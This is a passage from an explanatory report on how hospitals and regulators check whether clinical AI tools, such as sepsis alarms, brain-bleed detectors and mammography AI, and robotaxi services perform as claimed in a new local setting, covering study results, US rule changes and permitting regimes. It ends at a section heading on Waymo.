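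Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by running the new version silently at three hospitals in the Boston area. They did not retrain it and used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. The AUC was 0.86, again within Epic's range. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases and produced about six false alarms for each correct one.

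Tuttle and colleagues then analysed the same data hour by hour. The usual method gives each patient one score. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This ignores any false alarms earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. In the hourly analysis, which checked whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. Muting the alarm for eight hours after it sounded, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53. Scoring each patient once is reasonable if the hospital wants a watch list, but the hourly figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to the latest alarm.

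### Worse accuracy, better care

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 2025) tested a different vendor's sepsis alarm in two children's emergency departments. The alarm alerted nurses when a child's score passed a threshold, and the team then met to discuss the child. After accounting for the threshold and for when alarms reached staff, the researchers found that the model performed worse than its vendor had reported.

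Children with sepsis nevertheless got treatment sooner after the hospitals adopted the alarm. Their average wait for fluids fell by 16.7 minutes, and their average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline statistical significance. The share who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study compared periods before and after the alarm was introduced, so other changes at the hospitals between 2021 and 2024 could explain some of the improvement. Still, a hospital that rejected the alarm for missing its advertised accuracy might have given up a real benefit.

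Savage and colleagues in Alabama tested a commercial AI tool that detects bleeding in the brain on 9,954 head scans. According to Willemink's summary in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, a blog post for the medical-data company Segmed, radiologists were right 99.5% of the time without the AI and 99.2% with it. They were already so accurate that the software could hardly improve on their readings. The AI also did not speed up their reports on scans with bleeding.

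### Brain scans

Emory University also tested its copy of that vendor's product after putting it into use. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri et al., 2025) covers 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with bleeding. Sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 93.6% in the evidence behind the product's FDA clearance, but specificity was higher, at 97.4% compared with 92.3%. At the rates in the clearance evidence, the detector would have missed about 200 bleeds and raised about 3,470 false alarms on these scans. It actually missed about 580 and raised about 1,170. Whether that is worse depends on how a hospital weighs missed bleeds against radiologists' time, though most patients would presumably consider it worse.

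The detector caught 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres and 75.2% of small ones. It also did worse on older bleeds than on fresh ones. A different mix of older and fresh bleeds can't explain the whole gap, because the detector caught only 86.8% of the fresh ones.

Emory's method for deciding which scans showed bleeding is a weak point. Rereading 48,208 scans was impractical, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, extract the answer from radiologists' written reports. In a check against labels from senior radiologists, its specificity for bleeds and their subtypes was 97%. If it wrongly recorded a bleed in just 1% of the scans that had none, about 450 of the 3,136 recorded bleeds would be false, and a detector that caught 93.6% of real bleeds would appear to catch about 80%. The researchers removed uncertain cases, which should have helped, but the true gap could still be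 much smaller than 12 percentage points.

Some drop in performance between controlled validation and clinical use is normal. The 2025 meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found that commercial products lost an average of about 8 percentage points of sensitivity and 3 of specificity.

Four other products performed better at one hospital in Seoul. In *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), sensitivity ranged from 85% to 92%, and the three products that gave a probability had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Three neuroradiologists read every scan, so the labels are much more trustworthy than Emory's. All four products caught every large bleed but missed between 17% and 35% of small ones, which suggests that Emory's finding about small bleeds is real. However,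 only 52 of the 436 patients had a bleed. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of first scans because of metal or movement in the image, earlier surgery or other complications, and a hospital using the product can't exclude those patients.

### Mammograms

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 past mammograms from the Grampian region of Scotland. With the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had actually recalled 5.0%. Mia was good at ranking the mammograms, with an AUC of 0.95, so the fault was mainly in the threshold, which made this failure one of the easiest to fix.

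The vendor calculated a new threshold from 16,204 local mammograms, and this exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate had jumped on a different date for each of four X-ray machines. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update to the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the update and 24% to 39% afterwards. The human readers' accuracy did not fall. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and caught 277 of 303 cancers. The first human reader caught 261 but recalled only 5.4% of women, so people would still have needed to check Mia's decisions.

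Mia's vendor had calibrated it on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but Grampian used the newer Selenia Dimensions. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem with Google's AI, which recalled 6.3% of women on the older machine and 10.9% on the newer one. Clinics with the newer machine could learn from both results before running their own tests.

Google's AI otherwise performed well on past mammograms from five British screening services. When cancers found later were included, its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. It performed similarly at all five services, although they used different machines and procedures. Google researchers took part in the study, but it covered nearly 116,000 women and reported results for every service.

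### Which results get published?

None of this shows how often vendors' claims fail. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them, and a hospital that tests a product privately and then drops it has little reason to publish the result. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, a 2026 review, could not formally assess publication bias and rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low.

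The published results could be biased in either direction. A vendor and a hospital that have worked together on a product will be more willing to publish a success than a failure. A 2025 review, *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, says that negative findings about brain-bleed detectors are now balancing the earlier enthusiasm, which suggests that the older literature was too optimistic. But an independent team has a more interesting paper if it finds a famous product failing than if it confirms the vendor's figure. Most of the papers also come from research hospitals, which treat unusually sick patients. In the 2026 sepsis study, the two systems represented only by large academic referral centres had the lowest AUCs. A small community hospital might get better results than the published record suggests.

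Studies that commit to several sites and report all of them are less exposed to this problem. They include the nine-hospital comparison of Epic's first model, the four-system test of its second and the study of five British services. Accuracy varied a lot in the first two and little in the third. That isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it makes it hard to believe that vendors' figures are generally worthless or that a hospital can safely assume they will hold.

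### Local tests or shared ones?

Youssef and colleagues argue for repeated local validation instead of external validation. They point out that researchers often choose external data because it is available, even if it doesn't represent the places where the model will be used. They also say that studies of whether a model is useful in practice are rare, so external validation becomes the final test by default. They base their approach on software engineering, where teams routinely monitor and retrain AI systems after release.

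Youssef and colleagues' strongest argument is that once a hospital has adjusted a model to its own patients, no other hospital is running quite the same model, so nobody else can have tested it. They see Epic's decision to fit its sepsis model to each hospital as an implicit acceptance of their view. However, the evidence that retraining helps is limited. All four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' 2026 study had retrained the model, so the study can't show how it would have performed without retraining. The version that had not been retrained reached an AUC of 0.86 in Boston.

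There is also a good case for keeping the shared studies, because many hospitals can't do the work alone. De Vries and colleagues doubt that most screening centres could gather enough data or would have the expertise to adjust a threshold, and suggest national datasets and a national framework. Comparing sites can also explain a failure, as it did with very sick patients and the first sepsis model, where a single hospital would have seen only a poor result. A shared protocol also stops each hospital from choosing the definition that makes its purchase look good. The 2026 sepsis study was in effect four local validations with the same rules, and it still recommends that every hospital run its own.

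Some questions need more patients than any one hospital has. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but even in a trial this large, that difference could be due to chance. Because the women were assigned at random, changes over time can't explain the difference in detection, whereas they might in the study of children with sepsis. Kelly and colleagues' silent trial in London covered 12 sites but found only 73 cancers, too few to compare the AI's accuracy with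 the radiologists'.

The Swedish result is strong evidence that AI can improve screening, but it comes from one country's clinics, so a clinic in Aberdeen can't use it to predict how many women the AI will recall on its own machines. The clinic can measure that itself without waiting for cancer diagnoses. In London, about two weeks of recall rates were enough to show that the threshold was wrong. Britain also plans to gather its own trial evidence on whether AI improves screening. According to the University of Glasgow, a follow-up to the Aberdeen study, due to start in autumn 2025, will test several AI products in a trial that includes 660,000 women.

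## How do hospitals validate a model locally, and who makes them do it?

Most of the tests described so far were research projects that took years to publish. A hospital that only needs to decide whether to switch on the disease alarm can work faster and doesn't have to publish its results. Britain's MHRA lists the main steps: tests on local data, checks on subgroups, a stress test of the workflow, calibration and a period of silent running. It also tells hospitals to plan these with the vendor during procurement. This is good advice because a hospital has little power to get a fault fixed once it has signed the contract.

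### Deciding what to test

Before anyone looks at data, the hospital writes down which patients the alarm covers, when it should sound, who responds and what that person does next. It also defines what counts as a case of the disease and decides which results would lead it to reject the product. If the purchasing committee makes these choices after seeing the scores, it can pick whichever definition makes a product it already wants to buy look better.

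This step alone can rule out a product. A hospital that wants to start treatment sooner has little use for an alarm like Epic's first sepsis model, which mostly flagged cases doctors already suspected.

The choice of outcome can also build in a bias that later tests will miss. In a letter to federal health officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The tool was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to have less access to care, and therefore lower costs, than equally sick white patients, so the tool recommended too few of them for extra care. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found the tool accurate for both groups.

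### Running the model on past patients

Next, the hospital runs the vendor's current version on the records of past patients. The sample should include every eligible patient over some period, including difficult cases that a vendor's study might have left out. Each score should use only what was in the record at that time, because a diagnosis code entered after discharge would reveal the diagnosis. The people who decide which patients had the disease should not see the scores.

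Just getting the model to run can reveal faults that written definitions would not. For example, the model may expect a blood result in different units, or look for a drug code that the hospital doesn't use. In its advice on local data, the MHRA says hospitals should make sure that the software can process the data at all.

The hospital can then compare its results with the vendor's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor claims 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the hospital tests the model on 5,000 past stays, 250 of them with the disease. The alarm catches 180 of the 250 cases, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 77%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Specificity is 92%, slightly better than claimed. When sensitivity is lower and specificity is higher, the likely cause is the threshold, because scores may run lower at this hospital.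 If both had fallen, the model would be worse at telling this hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones, and changing the threshold could not restore both figures.

An overall figure can hide a group for whom the alarm works badly. Suppose 50 of the 250 cases were in dialysis patients, whose blood results look abnormal even when they don't have the disease. The hospital breaks down its results and then tries a lower threshold:

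| | Vendor's threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught, all patients | 180 of 250 (72%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Cases caught, dialysis patients | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Cases caught, other patients | 155 of 200 (78%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| False alarms | 380 | 475 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 30% |

With the lower threshold, the alarm matches the vendor's overall figures again but raises 95 more false alarms. It still misses 20 of the 50 dialysis patients with the disease, which a committee looking only at the totals would overlook. The hospital could set a separate threshold for dialysis patients, monitor them another way or ask the vendor for a better model. The MHRA allows hospitals to adjust a product's settings as long as performance doesn't drop below safe levels. It would be sensible to apply that limit to each large group of patients as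 well as to the average.

Deleting a sensitive variable does not replace this check, because a model can often infer much of the same information from other variables, such as a patient's address or insurance. Some hospitals told the California Department of Justice that they had removed race from their data, but they did not report assessing how this affected bias.

### The silent trial

A threshold chosen to suit 5,000 past patients usually performs slightly better on them than on new patients. Hospitals can test it on new patients in a silent trial, where the model runs but staff don't see its output.

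The silent trial also tests the live data feed, which tests on old records can't do. In the archive, a blood result may be stamped with the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. An alarm that might seem to sound an hour before the doctors' diagnosis in past records would then sound an hour after it on the ward. Testing another 50,000 old records would not correct this error. A silent trial can also expose blank fields, network failures and shifts on which one nurse would have to answer ten alarms at once. In London, a silent trial showed that Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold.

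Because nobody acts on the output, the alarm cannot change which patients fall ill or what treatment they get, so the hospital can see how many cases staff would have caught anyway. This creates an ethical problem if the evaluators notice an alarm for a patient whom nobody is treating. The hospital should decide beforehand whether they may alert the staff. Evaluators can avoid this problem by looking at the scores only after patients go home, but by then it is too late for an alarm to help those patients during their stay.

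### Going live

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the alarm. Nurses may ignore it, or answer it so diligently that other patients wait longer. The hospital can find out by switching the alarm on in a few wards first and comparing them with the others. Choosing the first wards at random makes the comparison fairer. Such a comparison can also reveal a benefit that accuracy figures would not predict. For example, children were treated faster after two emergency departments adopted a sepsis alarm with disappointing accuracy.

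Even a fairly accurate prediction can harm patients, depending on how staff use it. The California Department of Justice describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that identified patients likely to miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others, and those who turned up would presumably face a longer wait or a shorter visit. The clinic would learn this by observing patients' waits and visits, because the model's sensitivity figures don't measure them.

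Once the alarm is live, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a nurse answers an alarm and the patient gets treatment so early that the disease never fully develops, the hospital's records will show a false alarm. This happens more often the better the alarm works, so the results of the silent trial may be the cleanest the hospital ever gets, and it should keep them as a baseline.

Hospitals have to monitor both alarm counts and diagnoses, because alarm counts alone can miss a drop in sensitivity. A hospital with 800 stays a week should expect about 108 alarms at the lower threshold, give or take 10 or so in a typical week. A week with 140 alarms should prompt a check of the data feed. Counting alarms is quick and needs no diagnoses, and it would have caught the jumps that followed software updates to Scottish mammography machines. But if sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, a hospital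 with 40 cases a week would see only eight fewer alarms a week, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The hospital would have to check the diagnoses, and over three months it would have about 520 cases, more than enough to notice the drop.

The hospital should also decide in advance who can turn the alarm off and what results would justify doing so. When the vendor releases a new version, the hospital can rerun the saved set of past cases before installing it.

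### How many hospitals do this?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey and found that hospitals tested models on their own data for accuracy more often than for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally, as were members of larger health systems.

In August 2022, California's attorney general opened an inquiry into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told the California Department of Justice that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They also generally knew little about how the models were built, because vendors treated important details as proprietary. The department does not say how many hospitals gave these answers, and it cited them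 to argue for a disclosure rule. Still, the hospitals had little to gain from admitting that they relied on vendors' assessments.

### What does FDA clearance cover?

The FDA clears a particular product for a stated intended use, based on evidence that the manufacturer submits. The manufacturer usually has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA does not test the product at each hospital that will buy it. Emory's detector of bleeding in the brain had clearance, but its measured sensitivity there was 12 percentage points below the figure in the clearance evidence.

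Some prediction tools inside health records escape this review because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion is that the software must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. The others are, roughly, that it works with ordinary medical information, that it supports health professionals' decisions, and that those professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. An AI that reads mammograms is therefore a device, but an alarm that relies on health records might not be.

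It is unclear whether the FDA treats urgent alarms as devices. Its older guidance indicated that software for time-critical decisions automatically failed one of the criteria, which would make a sepsis alarm a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of that language in January 2026 but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. A hospital should ask the vendor whether the alarm has clearance and, if so, for which version and use. If it has none, the hospital may be the first organisation outside the company to examine it.

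### Who asks for local checks?

In Britain, local validation remains voluntary. The MHRA calls it essential, but the Medical Device Regulations 2002 place the legal duty only on the developer.

In the United States, much of the pressure to validate models locally comes from professional bodies. The Joint Commission asks for local checks in its guidance on AI, and in 2026 it began certifying health systems, starting with Hackensack Meridian Health. The American College of Radiology also asks for local checks in an accreditation programme it announced in December 2026.

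Unlike a guidance page, certification gives hospitals an incentive to test their models. But the first hospitals to apply for a voluntary certificate are probably the ones that already test. The radiology programme also can't do much about the largest gap in federal oversight. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the Cures Act exemption, so radiology departments mostly use AI that the FDA already regulates. Other departments usually run the sepsis alarms and readmission scores that the FDA doesn't review.

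One federal duty falls directly on hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by healthcare providers, and its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs. Because the duty concerns discrimination, a hospital could meet it without measuring how many cases its alarm misses.

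### The rise and repeal of the federal label

The federal model cards began with HTI-1, a rule ONC published in January 2024. It gave developers of certified health-record software until the end of that year to provide the 31 facts, or "source attributes", for each predictive tool they offered.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the cards covered each tool's purpose, training, testing and funding, when its developer last revised it, which uses were out of scope, and whether it used demographic or social information about patients. Developers had to describe this in plain language and make it available in the software, either on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage each tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

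Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The California Department of Justice cites a 2022 federal report that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals used certified software. The rule therefore reached most of the market, although it required nothing of hospitals. It set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by disclosing a mediocre result.

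ONC proposed to scrap the model cards in December 2025, as part of a larger deregulation called HTI-5. The California letter summarises its four reasons:

- Most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute.
- The expected benefits had not appeared, and no published research showed that the cards helped health organisations to evaluate AI.
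- Technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar tools without having to disclose anything.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

The lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the cards had been mandatory for less than a year, and a study of whether they improved purchasing decisions would probably take longer than that to run and publish. ONC's complaint about other companies is stronger. A developer of certified software could reasonably resent a cost its competitors avoided, and ONC could not impose the same duty on companies that never sought certification. California replied that ONC should not let the least regulated companies set the standard for everyone.

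California also pointed to demand from buyers. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from members, and about 90% of them rated transparency as important. Members of a coalition on responsible AI are not a random sample, and calling transparency important in a survey is easy. The 36 health systems that went on to use the coalition's model cards that year are better evidence of demand. California suggested improving the federal cards if providers found them hard to use. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the issue opposed the removal.

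ONC went ahead on October 26, 2026, with a final rule that removed the model card requirement, along with the duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the cards current. The rule was otherwise much milder than the proposal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and left 39 intact, whereas the proposal would have removed 34. The government's estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms but was still studying it.

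ONC treated privacy and security differently from AI. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, a newsletter for investors that approves of the rule, reports that ONC dropped its plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria because healthcare providers objected that they would have to check software security themselves. Small and rural providers were especially worried, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment of AI by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, while the way a vendor explains its model is a design choice best left to the market. However, a rural hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either, and has no more bargaining power when it asks for that data.

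ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Only the discrimination rule would then cover a tool the FDA doesn't review. California pointed out that hospitals used the model cards to comply with that rule, because the cards showed which tools used race, sex or age.

### What must hospitals now get by contract?

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make the 31 attributes a contract term and to demand them again with every update. The failures in earlier tests suggest further terms. The vendor should state exactly how it defined a case and when it stopped counting alarms, which would have exposed the problem with Epic's first sepsis model. It should give results for each test site and machine type as well as the pooled figure. The hospital also needs notice before the model changes, access to the raw scores and the right to run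 the product silently before committing to it.

A contract can give the hospital a remedy if the figures are wrong, which the federal label did not. The risk is real, and in 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI developer over product claims that the state considered false. A hospital could make part of the payment depend on the local test, or reserve the right to cancel if sensitivity falls below an agreed level. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a case, or they would end up in the same argument as Epic and Michigan.

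Large health systems can probably get such terms. A small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, and it is also less likely to have staff who could run the test. Shared templates such as the coalition's model card would help, because a vendor that has already filled one in for a large customer has little reason to withhold it from a small one.

Hospitals also have to arrange the monitoring of a predictive tool after installation, because under HTI-5 no federal certification rule will require the developer to do it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alarms staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. The Medicare pilot in Texas shows the value of such records. Clinicians there reversed more than half of the software's decisions not to approve a treatment, and the pilot's vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on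 denials. A buyer would want to know both facts, but the label would have covered only who funded the tool.

The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Before then, a hospital can save a copy of every model card in its system so that it at least has a record of what each vendor claimed for the version now in use.

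## What must a robotaxi company show before it serves a new place?

In most American states, the state decides whether driverless taxis can operate, and cities have little or no power to refuse them. Texas, for example, has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. A 2025 Texas law requires a company to get state authorisation before it carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. To get it, the company mainly has to declare that its vehicles meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic laws and to stop safely if the driving system fails. The authorisation covers the whole state, so a company that already serves Austin doesn't need a second one for Houston.

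California requires much more evidence, but its cities can't refuse the service either. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it has notified the local authorities wherever it plans to operate. The notice lists the operational design domain, every public road the cars will use, the start date and the hours of service. A city's emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area during an incident, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, but the order lasts only as long as the emergency.

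Airports have more power over robotaxis than cities do because they control commercial traffic on their own roads. In 2025, San Francisco International Airport gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a three-phase permit. Waymo had to start with a specialist at the wheel, then carry employees, and then open the service to the public.

### What California wants to see

California adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. A company tests with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and then applies to open its service to the public. The minimum mileage depends on the vehicle:

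| | Robotaxis and other light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test miles with a safety driver | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Test miles without a driver | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Further test miles for certain changes | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Share that may come from other states | None | None | Up to 80% |

No state besides California requires a set number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. California's required mileage is far too low to measure how often the cars seriously injure people, but it forces a company to spend some time on the roads it wants to use.

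The company must drive its 25,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rules set no minimum for any one city in it. A company that applied to add two cities at once could drive most of the miles in one of them, as long as the DMV accepted the split. With 25 cars each driving 100 miles a day, it would finish in ten days.

Once a company has a deployment permit, it needs an amended one before it can:

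- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- operate in a new geographic area
- lift a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- add a new make or model of vehicle
- change its days or hours of operation.

Each amendment requires the further test miles and an updated *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The company can use simulations to support the safety case, but it must drive the test miles on public roads.

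New driving software needs no amended permit unless it changes one of the seven listed items, even if it alters how the car behaves at every junction. In its rules for driverless testing, the DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core contents. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped this requirement after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the filings would be a burden. The department can still request a current description at any time. California therefore examines a familiar system's move to a new city much more closely than a new system in a city already served. The mammography results in Scotland, where a software update to the X-ray machines roughly tripled an AI's recall rate, suggest that system changes in a familiar place deserve attention too.

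### Is a new city a new set of conditions?

Companies dispute whether a new area should require more miles of driving. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected to a draft under which a truck company would have to drive another 250,000 miles after "changing a geographic area without altering the ODD" (the operational design domain). On this reading, the domain is a list of conditions, and a new town with the same kinds of roads, speeds and weather doesn't change it. But California's legal definition of the domain includes the geographic area, so under state law a new town always changes it.

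Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows why the companies find this odd. According to the letter, Waymo's approved domain in California covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog, and excludes only widespread snow or ice. In November 2025 the DMV approved an expansion to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, which changed only the map, not the description of roads, speeds and weather. But two cities may both fit a description that broad and still differ in how often it rains, how people cross the street and how the police direct traffic.

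The DMV partly accepts the companies' argument for trucks. A truck company can drive up to 80% of its test miles in other states if conditions there are the same as California's or "comparable". In explaining "comparable", the DMV lists similar road types, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings, but not how other road users behave, which also affects accident rates. Robotaxi companies get no such credit for miles in Phoenix or Austin. The difference is defensible if highways in two states resemble each other more than city streets do, though nobody seems to have measured whether 80% is the right share.

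### What the DMV reads

The mileage is the simplest part of an application, and the safety case is probably the most informative. Covington, another law firm, counts 14 safety areas that the company must address. California's DMV evaluates the safety case, can bring in outside experts and can refuse the permit. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has for years only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments. It doesn't approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

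However, the company submits only a "comprehensive description" of its safety case. The description must explain how the evidence supports the argument, but the company can keep the evidence itself unless the DMV asks for more. The DMV says the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". That is surely true, but a reviewer who sees only a description, like a hospital reading a model card, can spot a missing topic more easily than a wrong number. The test for approval is also vague. The company must have done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", and Covington points out that the rules don't define this term.

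In a letter to the DMV, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency complained that the December 2025 draft rules relied too much on descriptions of how cars are designed to behave (SFMTA, 2025). For example, a company has to describe how its cars interact safely with emergency crews. The agency was confident that every applicant would say its system did this well, and it wanted records of what had happened on the street.

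Robotaxi applicants do have to submit some records, covering test mileage and the past year's collisions, hard braking and cases where a car got stuck. SFMTA had asked the DMV to make companies report mileage separately for each county and large city, but the December draft didn't include this. With only statewide mileage, a regulator can't tell whether a city's collision rate is unusually high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 20 collisions in 10 million miles across the state, and 10 of them happen in San Francisco. If the fleet drove 5 million of its miles there, the city's collision rate is the same as in the rest of the state. If it drove 2 million, the city's rate is four times as high.

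The draft's rule on hard braking had a similar gap because it covered only roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. The agency objected that San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving took place, had almost no such roads. A statewide threshold can therefore exclude most of the evidence from the city where the cars drive most.

If something goes wrong after approval, the DMV can restrict a service without shutting it down. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. The DMV can also require a driver in the car again, and it lifts a restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Local evidence is therefore still useful after launch, because the DMV can respond to trouble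 in one city without stopping service in the others.

### A second approval for carrying passengers

A robotaxi company with a DMV permit still needs a separate license from the California Public Utilities Commission to sell rides. The 2026 DMV rules did not change the commission's requirements. The commission requires a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders learn to use the service, how they get help and what the company does after a crash.

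If a company with a driverless permit changes its operations in a way that materially affects the plan, it should submit an update for approval. Waymo did so in January 2026, about ten weeks after the DMV approved its larger map. The update also covered a new vehicle, which Waymo said it would add to its paid driverless service once the commission approved. For an earlier expansion in 2025, the commission's approval came about six weeks after the DMV's.

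Anyone can file a protest within 20 days of such a request, so a city can object here even though it has no vote at the DMV. The two approvals also require different evidence: the DMV mostly looks at whether the car can drive, while the commission looks at whether a passenger in a stopped car at midnight can reach somebody who will help. A company could show that its cars can drive everywhere and still have too few staff to help passengers in a city it has just entered.

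### New York City

New York City is the main American exception to state control, because a company needs approval from both the city and the state to test there. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that the city gave Waymo a six-month permit in 2025. Waymo had to keep a driver behind the wheel at all times. Such testing partly serves the same purpose as a hospital's silent trial, since the system encounters real local cases while a person limits the harm it can do.

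Waymo drove thousands of autonomous miles under the permit, submitted 10 reports and met New York City's transportation department more than 20 times, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). It still could not launch, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have allowed driverless service in New York State outside the city. In June 2026 Waymo was operating in 10 other American cities but not in New York. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its absence to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

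A city may have good reasons to worry about taxi drivers' jobs, but a robotaxi company can't resolve that worry by driving more test miles. If officials weigh jobs and safety in a single decision, the company can't tell what further evidence would change the outcome, and has less reason to gather any.

In the summer of 2026, New Yorkers began to see Tesla's Cybercabs on the streets with people in the driver's seats. It was city officials who contacted Tesla, after noticing the cars. The city's transportation department said Tesla needed no permit because it was testing a driver-assistance system, which requires a human to pay attention at all times. Waymo had also kept a human at the wheel, but it needed both permits because it was testing a system designed to do all the driving itself.

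The amount of evidence a company must give can therefore depend on how it classifies its own product. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, told Khalifeh that Tesla had "deliberately confused the market" about what its system could do. California's rules also exempt driver assistance, but the DMV says it can consider a company's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media when deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. A company that advertises a car to customers as self-driving will therefore find it harder to classify the car as driver assistance with the state.

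### Germany and Britain

Since 2021, German road traffic law has required a federal operating permit for a driverless vehicle and a separate approval, from an authority in the relevant state, for the area where it will run. The permit concerns evidence about the artefact, and the area approval concerns evidence about its inputs. The federal authority can examine the brakes and computers once, and the state authority can concentrate on whether the vehicle suits the local roads. An operator that moves to another state needs a new area approval but can keep its vehicle permit.

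Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can apply for a national permit to run an automated passenger service. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the government can't grant the permit without the consent of the local licensing authority, such as Transport for London.

A country can require companies to gather local evidence without giving local government the final decision. California, for example, requires miles on the roads in question but gives the city no veto. Giving local government the decision also doesn't guarantee any testing, since a British authority could in principle refuse its consent without any test on its streets.

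### Waymo's own check

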